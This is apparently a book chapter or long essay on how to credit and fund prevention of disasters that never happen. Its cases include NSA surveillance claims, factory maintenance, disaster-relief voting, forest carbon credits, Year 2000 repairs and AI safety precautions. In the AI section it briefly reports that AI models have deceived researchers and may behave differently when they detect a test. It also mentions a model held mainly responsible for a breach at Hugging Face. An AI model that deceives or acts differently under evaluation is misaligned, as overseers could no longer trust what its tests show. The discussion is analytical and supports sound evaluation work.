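ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how officials defended these two programmes. On 18 June the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that they had provided "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events". He soon put the number at 54, saying the programmes had contributed to the government's understanding in all of these cases and helped to disrupt plots in many. Others dropped these qualifications. One congressman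 told voters that the telephone records alone had interrupted 54 plots in the United States, and an NSA slide read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED".

Alexander's breakdown did not support these versions. According to the Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says*, he counted 42 plots and 12 people who had given terrorists material support. Only 13 of the 54 cases had a link to the United States. At a later hearing, under questioning from Senator Patrick Leahy, Alexander agreed that not all of the cases were plots.

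The full list was secret, so the public could not check it. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, had access to classified documents and briefings. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examines the 12 cases on the list that involved telephone records. The board let the intelligence agencies correct factual errors in its draft analysis of these cases but did not show them its conclusions.

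For each case, the board asked what the records had contributed and whether investigators could have got the same result with more targeted methods, such as demanding one suspect's records from a telephone company. The NSA's programme had some advantages over these methods. Its analysts could search almost instantly instead of waiting days or longer. They had five years of records, while the companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. They could also look at a suspect's contacts, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

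The board then sorted the cases by how the records had helped. Some cases appear in more than one row.

| What the records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped to sort leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
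| Helped directly to discover a plot | 0 |
| Helped directly to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The added details nearly always repeated what the FBI had found independently, and the speed of the searches had not stopped any attack. The one newly identified suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The board concluded that the programme had not made "a concrete difference" to any investigation of a threat to the United States.

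Defenders of the surveillance used a wider definition of success. A spokeswoman for the House Intelligence Committee told ProPublica that in all 54 cases the two programmes had stopped plots or jailed terrorists before they could plot further. Jailing somebody who finances terrorists may prevent a later attack, but that does not make the case a thwarted attack. The board accepted that intelligence can be valuable even if it does not stop a plot by itself. It also saw some value in the five cases that showed no American link, because investigators could turn to other leads.

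Two of the board's five members dissented from the majority's view that the programme was illegal, according to Charlie Savage of the New York Times, quoted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*. An evaluator has to judge legality separately from effectiveness, since a programme's legality does not determine whether it prevents attacks.

A defender can also compare the telephone records programme to a smoke alarm, which may be worth having even if it has never detected a fire. Even if the programme could be expected to stop one attack every seven years, there would be about a 37% chance that it stopped none in the seven years the board reviewed. The lack of thwarted attacks is weak evidence against the programme by itself. The lack of smaller successes is stronger evidence, because if the programme's speed and reach were going to be decisive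 in a future emergency, they should sometimes have produced useful information that the FBI could not easily get elsewhere. The agencies' own best examples contained almost none.

The programme that replaced this one under the USA Freedom Act did little better. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that it led to only 15 intelligence reports and gave the FBI unique information only twice.

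### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask three questions about any claim to have stopped a catastrophe: Was the threat real? Did the effort supply something new? Would another source have supplied it in time? ProPublica's account of the four cases that the NSA made public partly answers these questions.

| Case | Was there a real threat? | Did the NSA supply something new? | Would another source have supplied it? |
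|---|---|---|---|
| Najibullah Zazi's plot to bomb the New York subway | Yes | The NSA said an email it intercepted led to him | Perhaps: the FBI could already monitor such accounts under older laws |
| David Headley's plot to attack a Danish newspaper | Yes | Disputed: ProPublica found that a British tip led to him | Yes, if ProPublica is right |
| Alleged plot against the New York Stock Exchange | Doubtful: nobody was charged with planning an attack | An FBI official said surveillance had helped | Not clear |
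| Basaaly Moalin, who sent $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group | He supported terrorists but was not accused of planning an attack | Yes, telephone records led to him | Perhaps: Senator Ron Wyden said a court order would have been enough |

The answers in the last column depend on what the auditor counts as the effort. In the Zazi case, the FBI's older powers count as a backup if the auditor is asking whether the newer surveillance laws were necessary, but as part of the effort if the auditor is assessing all American surveillance.

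When the answers are uncertain, the auditor can give each a probability. Suppose an agency claims to have stopped ten attacks. In each case, there is an 80% chance that the attack would have gone ahead without intervention. If so, there is a 50% chance that the agency supplied something new, and if it did, a 25% chance that nobody else would have supplied it in time. The probability that the agency made the difference in each case is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.1, so the expected number of attacks it prevented is one.

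Audits can expose exaggeration, but they can also miss successes. Some terrorists may give up a plan because they fear surveillance, which leaves no case to examine. The auditor also depends on records that the claimant wrote, and should examine a random sample of the claimant's other work as well as the successes the claimant chose. A claimant that expects the audit to affect its funding has more reason to choose those successes carefully.

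### What to write down beforehand

Auditors can do better if people record their predictions before anybody knows the outcome. In 1976 the officials preparing for swine flu described its probability only as "unknown" and never agreed what would make them stop, so it was hard to hold them to anything later. Ross Anderson's survey of Cambridge University's computers was more useful because he published it three weeks before the Year 2000 date change.

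Karger and colleagues suggest asking for three forecasts: one for the world as it stands, one assuming a policy starts immediately, and one assuming it does not. The first may already include some chance that somebody will adopt the policy, so the forecast without the policy is a better baseline for measuring its effect.

Suppose a charity plans to kill the rats on an island where they eat a rare bird's eggs. In 2026, it could publish a record like this one.

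| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The effort | Killing the rats on this island |
| The predicted harm without it | A 60% chance that the bird dies out here, allowing for the chance that another charity steps in |
| The predicted harm with it | A 10% chance that the bird dies out here |
| The date | The end of 2036 |
| What would show the danger to be unreal | Stable numbers until 2031 on a similar island where nobody kills the rats |

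These probabilities already allow for doubt about whether the rats are a danger. The expected risk reduction is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. If the bird survives until the end of 2036 and we have learned nothing else, the probability that the effort saved it is 0.5 divided by 0.9, or about 0.56. This assumes that killing the rats could not itself wipe out the bird.

If the second island's bird population stays steady despite the rats, the charity should get much less credit. Someone who doubts the danger should help choose the island in advance, because afterwards either side could find a reason to call the comparison unfair.

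The charity still has an incentive to exaggerate the 60%, since no outcome on its own island can prove that figure wrong. It should therefore also predict how many pairs will breed on the unprotected island each year. An evaluator can score those forecasts, and should lower the 60% too if the charity keeps predicting losses that do not happen. The predictions need dates, because otherwise the charity could always say that the losses were still to come.

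## Paying for prevention without rewarding exaggeration

The charity that wants to save the bird on its island could raise more money by exaggerating the danger. But if it describes the danger honestly and the bird survives, its supporters may lose interest because nothing seems to have happened. Funders can therefore err by paying too little for prevention that works or by paying for protection against dangers that never existed.

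### Urgent repairs and neglected maintenance

The title of Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) came from an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman did more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. In most of them, urgent work had pushed out the work that would have prevented the emergencies.

A manager whose factory is missing its targets can have staff work harder, which raises output immediately, or have them maintain the machines and look for the causes of defects, which raises output later. Staff under pressure first cut their breaks and work overtime. When they have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance. Output rises again, because the machines do not wear out right away. Months later the machines break down more often, the factory falls further behind, and staff have even less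 time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap".

Suppose a crew spends 40 hours a week on maintenance. If it stops, it gains 40 hours a week for production, and the manager's figures will look better for the first three months. But if each skipped hour causes two hours of repairs three months later, the crew will then lose 80 hours a week to breakdowns.

The cycle can also run the other way, since fewer breakdowns leave more time for maintenance. But the factory first has to shut down machines that still work in order to service them, so output falls before it rises. Managers who do not expect this may conclude that the new method has failed and abandon it.

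Managers may also learn the wrong lesson from putting pressure on staff. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers who suspect that people are lazy demand the six more hours of productive work a week that they need from each person. Each person finds two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training. The managers see only the six hours, so they overestimate the extra effort by a factor of three and feel they were right about the laziness. The pressure causes breakdowns, but only months later, and the managers blame the staff again.

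These companies also promoted people who rescued failing projects, so people whose projects never needed rescuing lacked this route to promotion. The rescuers then tended to promote others like themselves. One project leader admitted that he had risen this way.

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. A team led by Winston Ledet built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a game that let staff experience several years of neglect or maintenance in a few hours. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7%. Staff at the plants that adopted it first may also have been the keenest to improve, so the programme may not have caused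 the whole difference.

Ledet later took the game to a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers who had played the game expected this and carried on. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, though some of that fall may have come before the programme began in 1994. A smaller result is easier to credit to the programme. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The team had known how to do this for eight years but had believed it had no time for improvements.

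### What voters reward

Politicians face a similar problem, because voters see the help that arrives after a flood more easily than the flood that a levee prevented. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for national swings.

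Relief spending won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county if the government raised relief there from $1 to $10 a person. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% increase in relief nationwide would cost roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes, had no measurable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

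Preparedness was nevertheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Both figures are uncertain, and the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first. Their estimate is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund. If officials had already funded the best ones, the next dollar would have prevented less.

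Voters may fail to reward preparation because they cannot see what would have happened without it. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either, which suggests that the problem is not just that benefits arrive after the politician has left office. The type of payment seems to matter more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris, so they may have been rewarding the money they received rather than relief in general.

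In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge the idea that voters do not care about prevention. They asked 2,932 American adults in 2021 whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Support for prevention remained higher than support for relief even after people considered arguments for relief. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. Real ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures.

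These findings are compatible with the election results. People taking a survey can read what a governor spent on prevention, and people voting on a ballot measure can read a description of it, but most voters in a presidential election probably don't know what the government spent on flood control in their county. Politicians who want credit for prevention may therefore need to publicise it, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

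Voters may also have good reason to be suspicious. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model of elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. Fully rational voters in the model knowingly re-elect politicians who spend too little on prevention, and would punish those who spent more.

Suppose, for example, that 90 of every 100 politicians are honest and the other 10 want to steer contracts to their friends. If the honest ones all keep spending low, anybody who proposes an expensive levee is probably one of the 10, so voters are right to remove that person. The honest politicians know this, so they keep spending low, and the levee doesn't get built even if everybody in the town agrees that it's needed.

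A model like this can show that voters may neglect prevention without being shortsighted, but it can't show that suspicion is the real cause. An experiment described in *Who Do You Trust?* gives some support to the suspicion explanation. Players could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster, and a leader who knew the true cost could exaggerate it. When the rules allowed leaders to gain from excess contributions, the other players trusted them less and contributed less. Exaggeration by some people can therefore leave even honest requests for prevention money underfunded.

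### Blame that falls on one side

A manager who neglects a worn pump may still spend too much guarding against a well-known danger. Few people will know that anyone could have prevented the pump's failure, but everyone will ask who ignored the warnings if the well-known danger strikes.

Quiggin uses this difference to explain the spending on the Year 2000 bug. People who argued for fix on failure had little to gain if they were right, because the savings went to their organisation. If something broke, they could be blamed for it, whether or not the bug was the cause. People who wanted to check everything risked almost nothing, because they could attribute a quiet New Year to their own work.

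Suppose a manager can spend $1 million on repairs to remove a 1% chance of a failure costing $20 million. The expected loss without repairs is only $200,000, so the company would do better to wait. But most managers would pay for the repairs, because a failure might end their careers and they lose nothing if the repairs were unnecessary.

Quiggin thought that lawsuits made the imbalance worse. Jurors could easily understand the bug and had little sympathy for organisations that had knowingly ignored a small risk, so he considered a lawsuit almost certain to succeed against one that had skipped comprehensive repairs and then suffered a breakdown. This would help explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits, although he noted that people in those countries also read one another's news. Nobody seems to have sued an organisation for spending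 too much, but few cases over breakdowns came to court either, so his prediction about juries remains largely untested.

Consultants profited from the alarm, but Quiggin thought they amplified an existing fear. He saw the deeper problem as a shortage of sceptics. People are reluctant to speak up because everybody shares the savings if they are right, but they face many of the consequences alone if they are wrong.

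One-sided blame gives people a reason to overspend, but it does not prove that they did, because the same incentives exist when a danger is serious. The blame is not always one-sided, either. Critics attacked the officials behind the swine flu programme for acting on a false alarm, but that vaccine had paralysed people, whereas an unnecessary software check has no victims anyone can name.

### Credits for forests that nobody cut down

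Forest carbon credits pay people according to a counterfactual. A project earns credits by protecting forest that somebody would otherwise have cleared, and companies buy the credits to offset their emissions. Each project therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how much forest would have disappeared without the project.

Developers usually set the baseline before a project began. They chose a reference region, measured how fast it had been losing forest, and projected the loss forward, often for ten years. An outside certifier, most often the non-profit Verra, had to approve the method, but developers could choose between several methods and had some freedom in choosing the region. A baseline could also become wrong without any dishonesty, for example if crop prices fell and farmers across the country cleared less land.

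Thales West and colleagues tested 26 forest conservation projects in six countries (*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, 2023). For each project, they built a "synthetic control" from similar forests that had no project, weighted so that their combined rate of tree loss before the project began was about the same as that of the project's forest. They then estimated the project's effect from any later difference in tree loss between the two.

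Suppose the project's forest had been losing 10 hectares a year, while two other forests had been losing 6 and 14, which is also 10 on average. After the project begins, the other two lose 4 and 12 hectares a year, an average of 8. If the project's forest loses 7, the project has saved 1 hectare a year. A developer who had set the baseline at 20 would claim to have saved 13.

West and colleagues found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The 18 projects with enough public information were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. Only about 5.4 million of these, or 6%, would have represented real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset emissions, nearly three times the 5.4 million.

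Developers and certifiers objected to the comparison. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), Edward Mitchard and colleagues argued that the satellite data were unsuitable, that the comparison forests were poorly matched to the projects, and that calculation mistakes had made the projects look worse. Mitchard had co-founded a company that maps forests for carbon projects, but the objection about matching still deserves an answer. If a road has just reached a project's forest, the forest's past losses will not show how much danger it is in now, and comparing it with a forest that has no road will make the project look useless.

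Other studies report better results for the projects but do not support their baselines. Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared small plots inside 40 projects with similar plots elsewhere, in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*. Deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects over their first five years. A project can achieve this reduction and still sell far too many credits if little of its forest was in danger to begin with. Benedict Probst and colleagues (2024) combined earlier research in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* and estimated that about 25% of the credits for avoided deforestation were real. That figure is not directly comparable with the 6%, because West and colleagues counted the credits that projects had expected to generate, not those they had been issued. The true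 share is uncertain, but several methods indicate that developers received credit for much more deforestation than they had prevented.

### A bonus for no catastrophe

A funder who wants to avoid baselines could promise a flat bonus of $100,000 to any team whose catastrophe does not happen, which resembles payment by results. For example, some teams might face a real hazard with a baseline risk of 0.5 that diligent work reduces to 0.1, while others guard against a hazard that does not exist.

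| Team | Chance of receiving the bonus | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard, diligent | 90% | $90,000 |
| Real hazard, idle | 50% | $50,000 |
| Imaginary hazard, diligent or idle | 100% | $100,000 |

The bonus gives a team with a real hazard a reason to work only if the work costs it less than $40,000. A team that can choose its hazard does best by choosing an imaginary one and doing nothing. If there are 100 teams in each row, the funder pays 240 bonuses, or $24 million. The diligent teams have prevented 40 catastrophes, so the funder has paid $600,000 for each catastrophe prevented.

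The bonus works even less well for rare catastrophes. A smoke alarm that reduces the chance of a fatal fire from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 raises the chance of a bonus by only 1 in 2,000. To persuade somebody to do $10,000 of work for that reduction, the bonus would have to be at least $20 million, and somebody who did nothing would still collect it 99.9% of the time.

Fining teams $100,000 if the catastrophe happens gives them the same reason to work, and nobody can profit from an imaginary hazard. This can suit a company that created the hazard, such as the owner of a chemical plant, but not people who volunteer to protect others, because they could avoid the fine by not volunteering. The fine is also too weak an incentive if the catastrophe would do far more damage than the team could pay for.

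### Four other ways to pay

The funder could instead pay $250,000 multiplied by the expected risk reduction, judged in advance. The diligent team would receive 0.4 × $250,000, or $100,000, and the other teams would receive nothing. Luck would not affect the payment, and the team would have the money when it needed it. But somebody has to estimate the reduction, and a team guarding against an imaginary hazard could still collect $50,000 by convincing the funder that there was a 50% chance the hazard was real. That payment would be reasonable if the evidence supported 50% at the time and fraudulent if the team had made the evidence up, but the outcome would look the same in both cases.

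Paying for measured changes in the hazard, or in the barriers against it, leaves less room for persuasion. A refinery can count pump failures, and an engineer can test whether a reactor's emergency pumps start. But people may improve the measurement without reducing the risk. For example, a funder who paid for each device checked during the Year 2000 effort would have paid for checking microwave ovens. People may even enlarge a hazard to be paid for removing it. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, 2015) found that some chemical plants that earned credits for destroying climate-warming waste gases produced record amounts of those gases once this could earn them more credits.

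A third option is to wait and pay for audited results. The auditor can use evidence that nobody had at the start, such as what happened to people without protection. If the auditor establishes that the hazard was real, the formula for a non-event gives a 0.44 probability that the diligent team prevented a catastrophe. The team would receive $250,000 times that probability, or about $111,000, but only in the 90% of cases without a catastrophe, so its average payment would again be $100,000. A team whose hazard proved imaginary would receive nothing.

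This rule's weakness is that the team has to pay its staff in the meantime, and only a rich organisation or one with patient lenders can wait ten years. The auditor must also estimate what would have happened without the team's work, and the argument over West and colleagues' comparison forests shows that experts can disagree about such estimates even with satellite records. A funder who fears overpaying may keep asking for more evidence until the team gives up.

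None of these rules gives a team much reason to find out that the hazard it works on isn't real, since that finding would end its funding. A funder could also pay for evidence that a danger is small. Suppose a programme costs $1 million a year and is due to run for ten more years. The funder could promise the team $2 million for showing that the programme is unnecessary and still save $8 million.

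If the funder pays this reward only for reassuring results, researchers will be tempted to design tests that miss real hazards. It is safer to choose a test that would probably detect a real hazard and agree to pay for it whatever the result. People might also raise false alarms to be paid for ending them, so the reward should cover only dangers that somebody else is already spending money on.

| What the funder pays for | When it works well | Main fault |
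|---|---|---|
| Expected risk reduction, judged in advance | Independent people can estimate the risk | Rewards persuasive exaggeration |
| Measured changes in the hazard or barriers | The measurement closely follows the risk | Rewards improving the measurement, or enlarging the hazard first |
| Audited results later | Good comparisons will become available | Leaves teams short of money and still needs a counterfactual |
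| Evidence that a danger is small | People are already paying for precautions | Can reward false reassurance |

A funder can combine these rules so that each limits the faults of another. It could pay most of the cost in advance, based on an independent estimate, and make a smaller payment when tests show that the barriers work. It could then audit a random sample of old projects and stop funding teams that had repeatedly exaggerated. The audit gives teams a reason to be honest at the start, and the early payment lets honest teams survive until the audit.

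Quiggin proposes adding proper evaluation afterwards and an official sceptic. He models the sceptic on the Catholic Church's "Devil's Advocate", whose job was to collect evidence against people proposed as saints. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all the popes since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin takes this as a sign that the office had been a real obstacle, though a pope who wanted more saints might have created them anyway. Quiggin doubts that an official sceptic would have prevented the overspending on the Year 2000 bug, but he thinks one might have reduced it.

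### Who should set the baseline

In all these arrangements, people who are paid for prevention should not decide how bad things would have been without their work. Suppose a forest would lose 100 hectares without a project, and the project saves 10 of them. If the baseline is accurately set at 100 hectares, the developer receives credit for 10. If it is set at 200, the same work earns credit for 110 hectares, and doing nothing earns credit for 100. Inflating the baseline therefore earns the developer ten times as much credit as protecting trees.

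This can go wrong even when everyone is honest. If many developers estimate their baselines honestly but make random mistakes, those whose estimates are too low will expect few credits and give up, while those whose estimates are too high will go ahead. The baselines of the remaining projects will then be too high on average. Baselines also end up too high when developers can choose between several approved methods and pick the most generous.

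An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to approve a high baseline, while a funder short of money has a reason to insist on a low one. It would be better for a third party, paid from a common fund, to set the baseline. Verra's new rules, published in November 2023, move in this direction. Verra now supplies the deforestation figures for a whole country or region and divides the expected loss between areas according to their risk, so developers no longer choose their own reference regions. The new baselines can still be wrong, but developers have less opportunity to inflate them.

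The developer should still be able to submit evidence, since local people may be the first to know that a logging company has bought the land next door. The third party should check this evidence and publish the reasons for its decision. Leaving the decision to a third party may also help honest projects raise money, since the players in *Who Do You Trust?* gave more when their leaders could not profit from exaggeration.

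### Work that probably made no difference

Most worthwhile precautions against rare disasters are individually likely to change nothing, so even a funder with an honest baseline may hesitate to pay for them. Suppose a flood barrier costs $1 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion flood from 1% to 0.2%. It prevents an average of $8 million of damage a year, eight times its cost. But after a year without a flood, the probability that the barrier prevented one is 0.008 / 0.998, or about 0.8%. A city that paid only for barriers that had probably stopped a flood that year would never pay for this one.

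The city should base next year's budget on the expected risk reduction, which a quiet year barely changes. New evidence about the river could justify cutting the budget if it showed that the chance of a flood without the barrier was 0.21% instead of 1%. The barrier would then prevent only about $100,000 of damage a year on average, and the city should spend its money on something else.

Success often puts a prevention budget at risk. At Du Pont, a member of the team that built the maintenance model predicted that managers would take people off the work as soon as breakdowns fell, and that the breakdowns would then return. Company-wide cost cuts later took staff away from the programme and limited its growth.

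## Judging and rewarding work to prevent AI catastrophes

Some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that if they prevent an AI catastrophe, critics will say there was never any danger, as happened after programmers repaired the Year 2000 bug. The journalist Kevin Roose has already described a similar "crying wolf problem", in which people discount warnings about AI because companies keep releasing new systems and the world does not end.

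*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a forum post by a specialist in programming tools, treats the Year 2000 repairs as a success worth repeating in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The specialist hopes that preventing dangerous AI will go more like the Year 2000 effort than like the response to Covid-19.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such a catastrophe is coming. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle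 the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the doubt. In the formula for a non-event, their doubt is about q, the probability that the hazard is real.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to discover dangerous systems early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. Researchers have already observed some deception by AI models, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem. They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity and checks on people who try to buy the materials for biological weapons.

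These defences are backups, so the better they are, the less credit the safety work inside AI companies deserves. Avoiding a catastrophe would not settle the argument, because safety researchers could say their work had succeeded, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say ordinary institutions had coped.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate odds, but there is no record of similar events or precise model for an AI catastrophe, and people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure. Still, funders have to choose between projects, and a range of estimates can show them which disagreement matters most. Suppose a safety programme would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 if the hazard is real. Someone who sets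 q, the probability that the hazard is real, at 0.5 gets an expected risk reduction of 0.05, while someone who sets it at 0.001 gets 0.0001. They agree about how well the programme works, so they would learn more by paying for evidence about the hazard than about the programme. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

### Where the Year 2000 comparison fails

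The Year 2000 bug had a deadline, and everybody could see what happened when it passed. AI has no such date, so people who warn of a catastrophe can always say that it is still to come. People can favour a rule because a small risk worries them, without predicting disaster if nobody adopts it. Some critics overlook this when they treat old proposals to regulate models above a certain size as failed predictions.

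Programmers also knew how to repair the bug, so an organisation could count how many of its systems were ready. Researchers have proposed many ways to control highly advanced AI, but they do not agree that any will work. An evaluator therefore has no list of completed repairs to check.

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* points out that no new variant of the Y2K bug appeared after a bank sent its consultants home. But the risk from AI changes as companies release new models every few months and people who want to misuse them look for ways around the safeguards. The rule of three assumes a constant risk, so years without an AI catastrophe provide even less reassurance than it suggests.

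Most importantly, companies could test for the Year 2000 bug by setting a computer's clock forward to see what would happen if they did nothing. AI developers can test a model in isolation, but they can't release a future model into a copy of society. Unlike payroll software, a model may also behave differently when its instructions look like a test. Many claims about AI catastrophes resemble the claim that the Year 2000 bug would have made society collapse, which was just as hard to test.

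The historian Zachary Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, draws a more modest lesson from the Year 2000 bug. He thinks it shows how a cheap technical choice can become dangerous once electricity, banking and telephones depend on it, but not whether AI will end the world. Official American data standards, for example, had allowed two-digit years. Loeb would look at where organisations are building AI into such services. Dangerous dependence on AI is easier to test for, since an operator can switch off one AI component and see whether the service keeps running.

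### A precaution without definitive evidence

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. The company treated it as having "High" biological capability, which it defines as being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could put a model over it.

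The test results were mixed. On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, the models OpenAI tested outscored at least four-fifths of PhD-level experts, but none matched the experts' consensus answers. The models did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. Seven outside specialists who tried ChatGPT agent without its usual refusals thought it could greatly help people who had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could make even somewhat experienced people lose months of work.

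OpenAI added safeguards, including refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence.

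A trial that was already under way gives some evidence about the hazard. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so the trial tested the hazard with part of the protection removed.

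Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

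The trial would probably have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would have a negative result about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, and 27% of the time if AI tripled the odds. An evaluator who starts out undecided between those two possibilities should therefore lower their belief in a tripling from 50% to about 22% after a negative result. If the evaluator is instead undecided between no effect and a doubling, their belief in a doubling should fall only to about 40%.

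Results from computer-based tasks look more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference between the studies suggests that a lack of practical skill was still a barrier in 2025. Someone who looked only at the computer-based results would overestimate how easily novices could do harm.

None of this makes the "High" rating a mistake, since OpenAI chose it in July 2025, before the trial had ended, and a cautious release was reasonable given how severe the harm could be. But the trial doesn't show that the safeguards prevented any harm. Its participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, because the models were from mid-2025 and the novices might have learned to use them better.

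OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives that model the same rating, again as a precaution. A company can defend a precautionary rating for a while, but if it keeps giving one without better evidence, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the danger is growing. The trial could be repeated with each generation of models, adding a third group that uses models with their safeguards switched on. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much dangerous help the safeguards remove.

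An older precaution was eventually tested. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version because it feared people would misuse it, for example to produce fake news. It released larger versions in stages, and in November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No disaster followed, which suggests that the delay had averted little, although small misuses would have been hard to spot. The delay was short, and once it ended, outsiders could see what happened without it.

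### A model that was never released

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. If the model stays unreleased, nobody will see how people would have used it or benefited from it.

The test results could show that the model had a fault, especially if outside evaluators repeated the tests. To show that shelving the model prevented harm, an evaluator would also need to know how often the fault would have appeared in ordinary use and whether people would have caught it in time. Trials with a small group of supervised users could help answer this, as could the record of a similar model that another company released with the same fault.

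A developer that releases a model instead of shelving it will seldom leave it alone afterwards. Suppose a model would have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident if released. In 60% of those cases, the developer would notice the trouble and withdraw the model in time, which leaves a 4% chance. In half of the remaining cases, a rival's similar model would cause the accident anyway. Shelving the model therefore has only a 2% chance of preventing an accident. That could still justify a delay if the accident would be bad enough, but it is a fifth of the 10% that the developer might claim.

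An evaluator should also check the developer's reasons, because a company can shelve a disappointing or overly expensive model and call the decision a safety measure. A safety explanation is more credible if the company wrote down in advance which test results would stop a release.

Locking a model away can also destroy evidence. After the breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible. According to readers who quote the investigators' report in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the investigators could not run the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Locking the model away removes any danger from it but also stops anyone from testing how it would have behaved under slightly different conditions.

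### The Hugging Face breach as a precursor

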